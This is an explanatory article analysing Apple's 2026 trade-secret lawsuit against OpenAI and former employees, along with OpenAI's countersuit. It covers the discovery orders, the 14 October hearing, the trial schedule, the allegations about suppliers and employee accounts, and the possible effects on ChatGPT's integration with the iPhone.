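Its main example is that Liu allegedly told Peng in June 2026 to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to "start using them" more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports this allegation by Apple as Davila recorded it. Restoring a device normally erases what its user has stored, and using it afterwards can overwrite any remaining traces.

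Apple had not yet sued in June, and people often wipe a work device for innocent reasons, such as returning it to their employer. But planning to return a device is no reason to start using it more.

The defendants replied that Apple does not argue that Liu or Peng deleted or restored anything. If that is right, Apple has shown a risk that someone would destroy evidence, but not that anyone did.

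The two sides' forensic experts also reported different findings about Liu. Apple's expert concluded that he used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026, after he had left for OpenAI. The defendants' expert reported finding no evidence that he used such a file in connection with any AI platform. Both findings could be correct, because Liu could have used the file without giving it to an AI platform.

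Apple's case lacks a link between Liu's files and his work at OpenAI. Apple's finding could help establish one, but Apple would still have to show what he used this file for.

Davila declined to choose between the experts at this stage. But he accepted that Apple might lose logs and metadata that record when someone opened, copied or deleted a file, and he treated that risk as a reason to speed up discovery.

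### The discovery order of 13 October

Davila granted only part of Apple's request. He ordered the defendants to produce:

- the forensic images they had already made for the case;
- the checklists, guides, scripts and technical presentations OpenAI used in interviewing Apple candidates for its consumer hardware group, which includes robotics;
- all LINE conversations between Liu and Peng since 1 January 2026.

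The defendants had five days to hand over anything they had already collected for the case and 14 days for the rest. Davila also allowed Apple to depose Liu, Tan and Peng, which means questioning them under oath before trial. Apple has 30 days to do this after it receives all the responses. It may also seek testimony from OpenAI and io as companies, each of which must choose someone to answer on its behalf. Davila refused, for now, to let Apple question a fourth person.

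He also turned down Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research and development documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Apple will have to seek those in ordinary discovery. The refusal is significant because the metal-finishing allegation is the most serious one Apple makes against OpenAI itself. 凤凰网's *苹果诉OpenAI窃取商业秘密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese report on the order, adds that Apple did not get information about the work its former employees produced at OpenAI, though it could narrow its requests and try again.

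Several other requests depended on the phrase "Apple Originated Information". Davila found it "amorphous as currently defined" and gave Apple five days to discuss it with the defendants and propose something more precise.

Davila agreed with OpenAI on some points. He wrote that Apple's requests were still "quite broad" and that complying with them would be "onerous". He called OpenAI's accusation that Apple was trying to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous", but said it left out the fact that Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary identification of its trade secrets. That document is not public. It makes it harder for OpenAI to say it has no idea what Apple accuses it of taking, although the description may still be too vague to satisfy a court later.

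### The hearing of 14 October

The injunction and OpenAI's motion to dismiss were both on the agenda the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). Claims Journal reported that Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information.

Davila was less receptive to Apple's proposed forensic inspection of all devices and repositories that contained its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit the inspection to a small number of people. He said OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, and that it knew who they were.

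The narrower request was more realistic, but it somewhat weakened Apple's broader argument. Apple emphasizes how many of its former employees work at OpenAI, but its own lawyer has now told the judge that only a few of them are the problem.

Davila's remark was a strong hint about how he would rule, but judges can change their minds between a hearing and a written decision. The remark is still a bad sign for OpenAI because he made it only a day after issuing the discovery order, when Apple could have received little or nothing from it. He was presumably relying on what Apple had found in its own systems and on both sides' written arguments.

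To grant the injunction, Davila would have had to conclude that Apple was likely to win, or had at least raised serious questions about who should win. OpenAI had good reason to avoid such a written ruling, because it was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion and investors would have read the ruling closely.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made its October commitment at the same hearing. *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company agreed voluntarily. *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (MacDailyNews, 2026) calls the commitment "a voluntary concession".

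The commitment covers the trade secrets that Apple says its former employees took. Apple does not first have to prove that the information is secret or that OpenAI has it. The published accounts do not list the information, so the commitment's limits are unclear. It almost certainly covers the circuit-board presentation that Liu allegedly downloaded. Whether it covers an engineer's memory of which adhesives failed in an Apple test is less certain, because the two sides disagree about whether such knowledge is a trade secret.

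The reports describe a promise by OpenAI, which would in practice restrict what its employees can do in their work for the company. They do not say whether Liu and Tan also made the promise personally, as Apple's motion would have required. This would matter mainly if either of them left OpenAI, and even then their confidentiality agreements with Apple would still apply.

OpenAI's commitment lasts while the case continues, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). If Apple won at trial, it could ask for a permanent injunction to replace it. If the companies settled, they would probably write their own terms.

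OpenAI also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The reports do not name the 14, but they may well be Liu, Tan, Peng and the 11 other former employees Apple identified in August, who also total 14.

Imaging a laptop preserves evidence, so a copy made in October would still contain a file deleted in November. But imaging does not by itself let Apple see the evidence. Davila's order of 13 October covered images that the defendants had already made, so Apple may need a further agreement or order to get any new ones. OpenAI would probably want limits on any search, since its engineers' laptops also contain private messages and its own device plans.

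OpenAI denies having Apple's secrets, and its commitment not to use them doesn't show that it has them. AppleInsider nevertheless wrote in a headline that OpenAI "seemingly admits" having them.

### Whether OpenAI agreed or was ordered

When OpenAI filed its countersuit in November, Apple said in a statement quoted by Tsai that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information", whereas the October reports say that OpenAI agreed to stop.

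Both could be right, because lawyers often put an agreement like this in writing as a stipulation, which becomes a court order once a judge signs it. If Davila signed one after the hearing, Apple's statement is accurate but leaves out that OpenAI consented.

The evidence for a signed order is weak, however. The October accounts describe an agreement at the hearing. Two weeks later, a Brazilian report, TecStudio's *Juiz marca para julho de 2027 julgamento do processo da Apple* (2026), said Apple had won two important procedural victories, which it described as early access to evidence, but did not mention an injunction. Davila may have signed something since, but Apple's statement to the press is not enough to establish that. The reports support the claim that OpenAI agreed not to use the information, but they don't confirm that a court order now requires this.

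Apple's wording, which refers to stopping, also suggests that OpenAI was already using Apple's secrets, but Davila has not found that it was.

The difference would matter most if OpenAI broke its promise. A judge can hold a company in contempt and fine it for disobeying an order. Without an order, Apple would first have to go back to Davila and ask for one. But he has already said he is highly likely to grant an injunction, and breaking a promise made in his courtroom would be unlikely to make him more sympathetic to OpenAI.

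### What the commitment and orders leave alone

Neither the reported commitment nor the discovery orders stop OpenAI from developing its speaker or any other device. But OpenAI must do so without the disputed information, and that could cause problems if a design turns out to depend on it.

The reported terms also don't bar anyone from working at OpenAI, so Apple's former employees can keep their jobs there, including in the hardware division. Apple would have had difficulty getting such a ban under the DTSA even if Davila had granted a full injunction.

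Davila has also not found that OpenAI, Liu, Tan or anyone else stole anything. In his discovery orders he decided which evidence Apple may see, and in the October order he summarised Apple's accusations without ruling on them. A preliminary injunction would not have settled whether anyone stole anything either.

### The order of 27 October

Once the two sides had agreed on a narrower definition of the Apple information, Davila allowed more of the requests he had put off. According to InternetUA's *Apple отримала доступ до нових доказів у справі проти OpenAI* (2026), Apple can now seek information about:

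- Liu's use of ChatGPT, Claude, the coding tool Codex, OpenClaw and other AI services, on both work and personal devices;
- the devices, accounts and messaging apps through which Liu and Tan could have opened, stored or passed on Apple's confidential material;
- any deletion or destruction of such material, including when and how it happened;
- OpenAI's interviews with people from Apple, and what it did to keep other companies' secrets out.

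AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) also reported that the order covers employees' devices and tools, as well as OpenAI's recruitment practices.

The AI services matter because an engineer might paste a confidential document into a chatbot for a summary or help with a design. That could leave a record in the account even if the engineer later deleted the file from a laptop. If Liu did this with an Apple file, the record might show what he wanted from it, which Apple has so far been unable to prove. Finding no such record would support the defendants' expert.

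Davila also let Apple question representatives of OpenAI and io about work related to Apple's technology in batteries, power management and metal finishing. Two weeks earlier he had refused to make OpenAI hand over all its research documents on those subjects. Apple may therefore be able to ask who approached the metal-finishing company, and what that company made, before receiving the full set of documents.

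The defendants had 14 days, until 10 November, to comply. The answers may not become public for some time, if ever, because companies in trade-secret cases usually ask the court to seal sensitive material.

### OpenAI withdraws its motion to dismiss

Davila never ruled on whether Apple's complaint was good enough to proceed. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was originally due to be heard on 1 October, according to iClarified, and it was still pending after the 14 October hearing. OpenAI withdrew it on 27 November, the same day it filed its countersuit.

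All six of Apple's claims therefore remain in the case. OpenAI has not accepted that they are valid, and it can repeat many of its arguments when it asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for the other side. By then Apple will have had months to look for the evidence that OpenAI says is missing.

OpenAI may have decided that the motion would likely fail, given what Davila had said about the injunction. Winning it also carried a new risk, because OpenAI was now bringing trade-secret claims of its own. If Davila had adopted the strict test OpenAI proposed for Apple's allegations, Apple could have used that test against the countersuit.

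No later ruling on the injunction or on either company's claims appears to have been reported as of early December.

### The dates up to trial

Davila set the timetable on 28 October, after the two sides had submitted a joint proposal. These are the main dates in 2027, as reported by TecStudio:

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Both sides finish producing documents |
| 12 March | Discovery of facts closes |
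| 31 March | Both sides name their expert witnesses |
| 1 June | The lead lawyers meet to discuss a settlement and prepare for trial |
| 19 July, 9 a.m. | The trial begins |

The 1 June meeting is routine and does not mean the companies are close to a settlement. The lawyers must also use it to work out which disputes the trial still needs to resolve.

The countersuit may make the pretrial deadlines harder to meet. Davila set them a month before OpenAI filed the countersuit, and fact discovery closes only 15 weeks after that filing. In that time, OpenAI will want documents from Apple about a different set of employees and about Apple's dealings with suppliers. Either side could ask for more time, and Davila could move the pretrial deadlines without moving the trial.

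## What does OpenAI accuse Apple of in its countersuit?

OpenAI accuses Apple of getting OpenAI's hardware secrets from an employee who spent six months at OpenAI, threatening suppliers that work for both companies, and setting a "trap" for Apple employees when they leave. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets or trying to suppress competition. The accusations are awkward for both companies because each is attacking conduct much like the conduct it defends elsewhere in the case.

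### The twelve counterclaims

OpenAI's 81-page countersuit makes 12 counterclaims, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026). That is twice as many claims as Apple made in July. Press reports do not list all 12, but *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) names three legal grounds: theft of trade secrets under federal law, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law.

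The reports also don't say what OpenAI wants the court to award. The table shows what the law generally allows on each of the three grounds, which may differ from what OpenAI has requested.

| Legal ground | Conduct it best fits | What OpenAI must prove | What a court can award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret misappropriation (DTSA) | The returning employee | It had a secret and protected it, and Apple misappropriated it | Injunction, damages, and exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award |
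| Interference with contracts | Pressure on suppliers | Apple knew of a contract and deliberately disrupted it, and OpenAI lost by it | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages |
| Unfair competition (California) | Pressure on suppliers, and Apple's employment practices | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost OpenAI money or property | Injunction and restitution, but not damages |

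An order that stopped Apple from threatening suppliers might help OpenAI more than money would, since OpenAI has no device on sale yet. But no report mentions OpenAI moving for a preliminary injunction. Without one, OpenAI would probably have to wait for the trial to get such an order.

### The employee who went back to Apple

OpenAI first described this episode in a court filing on 14 October, the day of Davila's hearing on Apple's injunction. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) gives the fullest account. The man, who is not named in the public version of the filing, left Apple for OpenAI, worked there for six months and returned to Apple. His last day at OpenAI was 2 June 2026, so he must have joined around the start of December 2025.

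OpenAI alleges that he sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included detailed images of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, supplier information, standards for cosmetic finishes, and reports on how to coat and seal components. He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on his last day.

He then allegedly gave a presentation about OpenAI's product plans to Apple's senior leadership, including its vice president of operations in Asia. OpenAI says in the countersuit that he did this in July "at Apple's request", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. The Straits Times reports that he had seen OpenAI's roadmap for future hardware and details of a new device.

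OpenAI also suggests, based on the timing, that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". The reports describe no message or other evidence that he planned it in advance or that Apple sent him.

#### A hundred files or dozens

Reports of the countersuit give an apparently smaller number, saying he sent "dozens" of documents about a prototype to his personal phone numbers. Faisal mentions both figures but does not explain the difference.

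The figures are compatible. The October figure covers everything OpenAI says he sent to personal accounts, about one or more devices. The November figure seems to cover only documents about one prototype that he sent to phone numbers, perhaps through a messaging app. Or it may loosely describe the same files, since a hundred files is several dozen. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the higher figure, and 9to5Mac repeated it on the day of the countersuit, in a passage Tsai quotes. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would probably count some files twice.

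#### How strong the claim is

Law360 called the two companies' trade-secret allegations "nearly identical". The table compares OpenAI's allegations about the returning employee with Apple's about Liu.

| | Chang Liu | The returning employee |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Apple to OpenAI, January 2026 | OpenAI to Apple, June 2026 |
| How he allegedly took files | Downloaded them from Apple's network after he left | Sent them to personal accounts, some on his last day |
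| Alleged link to the new employer | Apple's expert says he used one file after joining OpenAI | Presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff |
| Evidence described in public | Messages, server logs and an expert's findings | OpenAI's summary of a forensic investigation |
| New employer's answer | It neither has nor wants Apple's secrets | It could not find any OpenAI secrets |

OpenAI's best allegation is that the presentation disclosed confidential information to senior people at Apple who could act on it. If they asked a new colleague to describe a competitor's unreleased products, they would struggle to argue that they had no reason to suspect he was breaking a duty of confidence. OpenAI had complained that Apple's own suit never alleged that Liu disclosed a file to OpenAI.

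OpenAI has published much less evidence than Apple. In October it said only that it "understands" the presentation took place, and the reports don't explain how it learned of a meeting inside Apple. If an Apple employee told OpenAI, Apple will want to know who it was and what else they passed on. OpenAI must also show that the presentation contained secrets, which it might not have if it covered only the general market for AI speakers or plans that Bloomberg had already published.

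OpenAI's claim about the effect on Apple's products is weaker. OpenAI said in October that Apple was using the information to make "a new push into AI-enabled products", and gave Apple's new line of smart home accessories as an example. But Apple was already developing home devices by June, before the alleged presentation, and a company needs much longer than three months to design and manufacture a new product. Apple could still have used the information in smaller ways, such as changing a price, a launch date or a feature.

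It is unlikely to help Apple if the employee sent the files from Singapore, since the DTSA also covers American companies' conduct abroad.

#### What Apple says about him

Apple answered OpenAI's October filing the same day. It said OpenAI first told it about the employee at 2 p.m. on Friday 9 October, and that Apple began investigating that afternoon. On Monday Apple wrote back that it "had been unable to locate any OpenAI confidential information", and asked for details to help it search further. According to Apple, OpenAI did not reply and went to the court instead. Apple also said the matter was unrelated to its own lawsuit.

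The Guardian, cited by Bot Mutiny, reported that Apple has policies to stop new employees from using a previous employer's secrets. After the countersuit, Apple denied using the employee to obtain OpenAI's confidential information.

Apple's search lasted only from a Friday afternoon to a Monday. It could easily have missed files on a private phone, where OpenAI says some of them went. In its reported answers, Apple also does not say whether the July presentation took place. It could settle that quickly by asking the people who are supposed to have attended.

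#### The same arguments from the other side

Several of OpenAI's criticisms of Apple now apply to its own claim. For example, OpenAI complained that Apple had described its trade secrets too vaguely, but OpenAI's October filing publicly describes its own secrets only by category. OpenAI can answer, as Apple did, that more detail would give them away.

OpenAI also lists supplier information among the secrets it says the employee took, although it had questioned whether Apple's supplier relationships are confidential. It treats standards for cosmetic finishes as secret too, which will make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss Apple's metal-finishing techniques as ordinary industry knowledge.

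Whether OpenAI took reasonable care is also in question. It blamed Apple's loose systems for leaving former employees with access to files. But by OpenAI's account, an employee of six months sent himself more than a hundred files about an unreleased device, and OpenAI found out through an investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. This does not defeat the claim, but Apple will probably ask how OpenAI missed it.

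Each company also complains that the other gave it too little warning before suing. In its August statement, OpenAI objected that Apple "never raised the specific allegations" before going to court. Apple now says OpenAI gave it too little information to search with and sued five days after first raising the matter.

Apple's accusations against OpenAI also make its own defence harder. It accuses Tan of asking job candidates about Apple's unannounced products, so it can hardly argue that asking a new employee about OpenAI's is acceptable. It relies on its policies for new staff, but it gave OpenAI little credit for saying that Tan told his team not to use other companies' secrets. If the employee did keep OpenAI's files, Apple's natural defence is that he acted alone and that Apple never received them, which is what OpenAI argues about Liu.

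Each company's best arguments as a defendant therefore weaken its case as a plaintiff. This may lead both to make narrower claims about particular files. It could also make a settlement more attractive, because if either company asks the jury to define misappropriation very broadly, that definition could be used against it.

### Pressure on shared suppliers

OpenAI says Apple has been "coercing and threatening" suppliers that work for both companies, according to the Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Apple Is Trying To Crush Its Hardware Ambitions* (2026). Its main allegations, as reported by Gulf News and Faisal, are that:

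- Apple demands that suppliers identify their projects for OpenAI and the employees who work on them;
- suppliers afraid of losing Apple's business have moved or rescheduled meetings with OpenAI so that Apple would not see them;
- one supplier moved OpenAI's production to a night shift;
- another dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple";
- Apple pressed at least one supplier to stop working with OpenAI altogether.

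The last two may describe the same supplier. OpenAI does not name any of these companies. *Apple sues OpenAI as its own suppliers Foxconn and Luxshare line up* (Hsiao, 2026) identified two large manufacturers that work for both Apple and OpenAI, but the reports do not connect either of them with these incidents.

#### What would make the pressure unlawful

Much of what large customers do with their buying power is legal, including Apple's practice of reserving factory capacity in advance. Apple can also generally stop buying from a supplier. OpenAI has to show that Apple went beyond hard bargaining.

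What OpenAI has to prove will depend on whether it had a contract with each supplier. Suppose a factory had signed a contract to make 100,000 speaker housings for OpenAI, and Apple, knowing this, threatened to cancel its own orders unless the factory pulled out. If the factory then broke its contract, OpenAI would have a fairly straightforward claim for interference. If the factory and OpenAI had only discussed the housings, California law would also require OpenAI to show that Apple's conduct was wrongful for some other reason, for instance because it broke competition law. The supplier in the countersuit dropped "planned" work, so it is unclear whether there was a contract to break.

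The night shift is weaker evidence of harm, because the supplier kept working for OpenAI. OpenAI may have paid more or waited longer, but neither is in the reports. A factory might also use a night shift because its machines are busy during the day, or to keep competing customers' staff apart.

Apple could have had a legitimate reason to demand employees' names. It requires its suppliers to keep its projects secret, and it alleges that OpenAI misled one supplier into using an Apple technique, so it may have wanted to check whether the same engineers were working on both companies' products. But a list of names and projects would also show Apple which suppliers were helping a competitor and what that competitor might be making. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if Apple threatened to withdraw orders when it asked for the list. Demands that began after Apple discovered the alleged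 metal-finishing episode would look more like an investigation than demands that began as soon as OpenAI bought io, but the reports give no dates.

#### Witnesses who do not want to testify

The suppliers are the obvious source of evidence, but if OpenAI is right, they have good reason to keep quiet, because Apple buys far more from them than OpenAI does. OpenAI may have left out their names to protect them. It can't keep the names from Apple indefinitely, since Apple is entitled to test the claim before trial. But according to Bot Mutiny, the lawyers agreed at the October hearing that only outside counsel would see certain documents, and the court could restrict access to the suppliers' names in the same way.

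A supplier's explanation might not be reliable either. A supplier that dropped OpenAI's work because it was unprofitable might blame Apple instead. One that hid its meetings with OpenAI may have feared unfair punishment, or may have known that its contract with Apple did not allow the work. Emails from Apple to suppliers would be much better evidence than anything a supplier told OpenAI, and OpenAI can ask for them in discovery.

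The Straits Times reported that Apple denied trying to suppress competition in the manufacture of AI devices. Apple's reported statements do not address the night shift or the dropped work, perhaps because Apple cannot tell which suppliers OpenAI means.

OpenAI's position is awkward here as well, because it accuses Apple of interfering with OpenAI's suppliers while Apple says OpenAI induced one of Apple's suppliers to break a promise. OpenAI could win on this claim and still lose on the metal-finishing claim, because the two involve different conduct and possibly different companies. But it will have to argue that suppliers should be free to work for anyone without suggesting that they can ignore their contracts with Apple.

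Apple describes suppliers as partners whose secrets and specialised work it has paid for. The more control Apple claims over their work for other customers, the more easily OpenAI can argue that Apple uses that control to keep competitors out.

### Work files in personal accounts

The third group of accusations concerns Apple's employees. OpenAI says Apple encourages them to keep company files on personal devices and in personal cloud accounts, then prevents them from properly separating work files from private ones when they leave, so that it can later accuse them of taking the files. OpenAI's filing compares Apple to the hotel in the Eagles' song "Hotel California", whose guests can never leave. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses Apple of trying to intimidate people who are considering jobs at other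 technology companies.

There is good evidence that Apple's files end up in employees' personal accounts. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) described Apple's use of iCloud Drive with employees' personal Apple accounts as "unusual". It also quoted Apple's statement in its motion that, after Liu left, he worked with his former team to return Apple information still in his personal iCloud account. Apple's lawyers presented this as a sign that he had at first cooperated, but it also supports OpenAI's description of how Apple's employees store their work.

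It is much harder to prove that Apple designed the practice as a trap. Apple makes iCloud and might use it for work simply because it is convenient. Such a trap would also be odd, because if Apple's secrets are scattered across thousands of private accounts, it is harder for Apple to show that it took reasonable care of them. OpenAI could use the evidence to attack Apple's trade-secret claims without proving intent.

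#### Whether Apple looked inside the accounts

More seriously, OpenAI alleges that Apple keeps accessing former employees' personal devices and accounts after they leave, to "monitor and ensnare" them. Pritchard reports that this includes reading a former engineer's iMessages. OpenAI and the two former employees Apple sued say that Apple's suit depended on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's messages.

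It matters how Apple obtained them. There are at least three possibilities:

1. Apple found old messages stored on a laptop it owned.
2. A laptop that Apple owned was still signed in to a former employee's account, so new messages kept arriving and Apple read them.
3. Apple signed in to the account itself, or used its control of iCloud to look inside.

The first is common in workplace investigations, and employees often sign policies that allow it. The second is more doubtful, because the person no longer works there and may not know that messages are still arriving. The third would be a scandal for a company that promises its customers privacy, and it could break laws against unauthorised access to accounts, but the reports describe no evidence of it.

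At least one important message appears to belong to the first category. Apple (2026) says in its complaint that Liu's remark about having another computer was in a message left on a former colleague's Apple-issued laptop. Apple would not have needed access to Liu's account to read it. But OpenAI's wording covers multiple messages and employees, and Apple has not publicly explained how it found everything it quotes.

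Even if Apple behaved badly, that would not make Liu's alleged downloads lawful. Federal judges do not usually exclude evidence from a civil case just because one side obtained it improperly, though they can penalise that side in other ways. OpenAI also has to show that it was harmed itself, and Liu and other former Apple employees would have a more direct complaint about their own messages than OpenAI does.

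#### Recruiting from Apple

OpenAI says Apple's restrictions harm it by limiting its access to talented engineers, according to Bloomberg's summary of the countersuit, which Tsai reproduces. One of those restrictions is a clause that bars people who leave Apple, for one year, from trying to recruit their former colleagues, Gulf News reported.

The clause against recruiting former colleagues may be the most vulnerable part of Apple's employment terms. California voids contracts that restrain people from working, and in 2018 a California appeals court refused to enforce a similar clause in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare*. But the employees in that case were recruiters, so the clause stopped them from doing their jobs. Apple can argue that its clause still lets a hardware engineer work as an engineer. A 1985 California decision had upheld a clause of this kind.

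If Tan signed the same clause, it would have applied until about February 2025, while io was hiring. Apple's contract claims rely on his promises of confidentiality, so a ruling against the no-recruiting clause would not defeat them. Such a ruling would mainly help OpenAI with future hiring.

OpenAI's own figures make it difficult to show much damage. It says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, which suggests that Apple's restrictions don't work very well at keeping employees. OpenAI can reply that more would have come without the restrictions, or that since July Apple's suit has frightened people who were thinking of moving. To prove either, it would need evidence such as candidates who turned down offers and gave Apple as the reason.

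OpenAI says it is unfair to accuse departing employees of theft because their employer's files are in their personal accounts, yet it accuses the man who returned to Apple of theft for sending files to his own. It can argue that the cases differ because Apple told its employees to work this way, whereas he chose to send the files, some of them on his last day. Apple makes a similar distinction between taking files deliberately and keeping them by accident, and says Liu took them deliberately.

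### Apple's response of 27 November

Apple called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit". A spokesperson told AFP that the case was about deliberate theft by OpenAI employees and "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". That is a reasonable answer to the argument about iCloud, at least for Liu's alleged downloads. It does not address the allegations about suppliers or the returning employee, which could be true even if everything in Apple's complaint is also true.

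Apple's accusation of distraction is somewhat plausible, because OpenAI raised the matter of the returning employee on the day of a hearing that went badly for OpenAI. But OpenAI had told Apple about him five days earlier, and its claim could be correct even if it was also tactically useful.

Apple says OpenAI is already under an order not to use Apple's information. The court's record of the 14 October hearing, as described by Bot Mutiny, gives this some support. The lawyers agreed to submit a proposed order that "will moot Apple's motion for preliminary injunction", but it is unclear whether Davila has signed it.

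Apple still has to answer the counterclaims in court. Federal rules normally allow 21 days, which would give it until about 18 December. It will have to admit or deny each allegation, including the one about the July presentation, unless it first asks Davila to dismiss some of the counterclaims. In that case, it can reuse arguments from the motion OpenAI has just withdrawn.

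## Could the dispute take ChatGPT off the iPhone?

Apple hasn't asked the court to remove ChatGPT from the iPhone, and OpenAI's countersuit, as reported, doesn't concern the integration or the app. But the companies could change or end their partnership themselves, and the lawsuit gives them more reason to. ChatGPT will most likely stay on the iPhone but become less prominent in Siri, a change that began before Apple sued.

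### What each side wants from the court

Apple ends its complaint with 13 requests about its confidential information, the evidence and money. None mentions ChatGPT. Apple also states that the alleged thefts "have no connection to" the companies' ChatGPT agreement.

Apple's request to bar OpenAI from possessing or using its "trade secrets and confidential information" could still disrupt ChatGPT on the iPhone if a judge granted it word for word. The OpenAI engineers who maintain the integration presumably have some confidential information that Apple gave them for that purpose, such as technical documents for unreleased versions of iOS. An order with no exceptions would stop them from using it.

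An order taking ChatGPT off the iPhone is unlikely. Federal rules require an injunction to describe specifically what it forbids, and Judge Davila has already made Apple narrow one vague definition. Claims Journal reported that the injunction he said he was likely to grant concerned former Apple employees' use of Apple's information.

In the countersuit, OpenAI accuses Apple of using its "size and wealth to forestall competition", as quoted by Faisal. The reported allegations are about OpenAI's hardware business, though the phrase could also describe how Apple has treated ChatGPT in Siri. No report of the countersuit mentions the breach-of-contract claim that OpenAI was considering in May.

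OpenAI may still bring that claim later in a separate case. In federal court, a defendant who doesn't raise a counterclaim arising from the same events as the plaintiff's case generally loses it, but a complaint about ChatGPT's place in Siri arises from different events.

### How ChatGPT could lose its place

The greater risk to ChatGPT comes from decisions the companies make outside court.

| What could happen | Who decides | What could trigger it | What a user would notice |
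|---|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT agreement ends | Either company, within the contract's terms | The contract expires, or one company accuses the other of breaking it | ChatGPT disappears from Siri, but the app still works |
| ChatGPT gets a smaller place in Siri | Apple | New Siri features or deals with other chatbots | More steps to reach ChatGPT, or a menu of several chatbots |
| Apple removes the ChatGPT app | Apple | A serious breach of App Store rules | No new downloads or updates, though installed copies would probably work for some time |
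| A settlement changes the partnership | Both companies | Damaging evidence, OpenAI's plan to go public, or the approaching trial | Anything from a better place in Siri to the end of the integration |

### Ending the agreement

Outsiders can't tell whether the agreement comes up for renewal before the trial, because its length is secret. Both companies have reasons to let it expire. OpenAI has to pay for the computing and is disappointed with the results, while Apple now has much better AI of its own. BGR's *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit* called Apple's version of ChatGPT "somewhat stunted" and said it did little to make Siri more useful.

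However, Apple kept ChatGPT in iOS 27, which it released two months after suing. Apple could have switched the feature off, even if by July it was too late to redesign the software. Keeping ChatGPT costs Apple little, since it reportedly pays OpenAI nothing. OpenAI has also kept answering requests from iPhones since filing its countersuit. Withdrawing would leave an opening in Siri for a competitor such as Claude.

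Neither company appears to have said since July whether it wants the partnership to continue. Apple confirmed in its complaint that the agreement exists but did not promise to renew it. In its August statement, OpenAI called Apple "one of the greatest companies of all time" and said it had offered to work with Apple to resolve the allegations, but did not mention the partnership. Apple's response to the countersuit, quoted by Tsai, doesn't mention it either.

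Apple told a court that its agreement with OpenAI was unconnected to the alleged thefts. That could make it harder for Apple to end the contract early over them, because OpenAI would point to that statement. But Apple could still let the contract expire, or end it for another reason if the terms allow.

If the agreement did end, people with the older Siri, including iPhone owners in the European Union, would notice most. Many people with Siri AI might not notice for weeks, because they get ChatGPT only when they ask for it.

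### A smaller place in Siri

Apple made ChatGPT less prominent when it introduced Siri AI, a month before it sued, so the lawsuit was not the reason. The ChatGPT agreement is not exclusive, so it allows Apple to add Claude or Gemini to Siri. It is less clear whether Apple could keep cutting back ChatGPT's own features, because the agreement may guarantee some of them.

The lawsuit could make Apple less willing to promote ChatGPT. For instance, Apple could leave it out of new features, or its App Store editors could recommend it less often. ChatGPT has frequently appeared on Apple's list of "Must Have" apps, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025). If Apple dropped it from that list, ChatGPT might lose some downloads, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that Apple dropped it because of the lawsuit.

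### Removing the app

Apple has removed a popular app during a dispute before. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the game Fortnite, in breach of Apple's rules, and Apple took the game out of the App Store within hours. A federal judge refused to order Apple to restore the game because Epic had caused the problem itself. But she stopped Apple from cutting off Epic's Unreal Engine, a set of tools that other developers used to build games. Fortnite did not return to the American App Store until May 2025.

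Apple's allegations against OpenAI are about hardware, and it has not publicly accused the ChatGPT app of breaking App Store rules. Apple's standard developer agreement has long let either side end it with 30 days' notice, so Apple may not need to show a breach to remove the app. But if Apple ended the agreement while suing OpenAI, OpenAI would almost certainly ask a judge to intervene. OpenAI would have a better argument than Epic did, because it would not have broken a rule to provoke the removal.

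Apple would also lose money by removing ChatGPT, but not enough to deter it. Its standard commission is $72 for a subscriber's first year, so ten million subscribers would bring in $720 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $416 billion in sales that Apple reported for its 2025 financial year.

Angry customers would be a bigger problem, because people who use ChatGPT every day for work would have a reason to consider an Android phone. They could still open ChatGPT in a web browser, but they would lose conveniences such as notifications. Removing the integration would be much less risky for Apple, since OpenAI itself says few people used it.

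### The lawsuit by X and xAI

Apple has already faced an antitrust suit accusing it of favouring ChatGPT on the iPhone. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court on 25 August 2025. *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that two weeks earlier Musk had threatened to sue and accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings.

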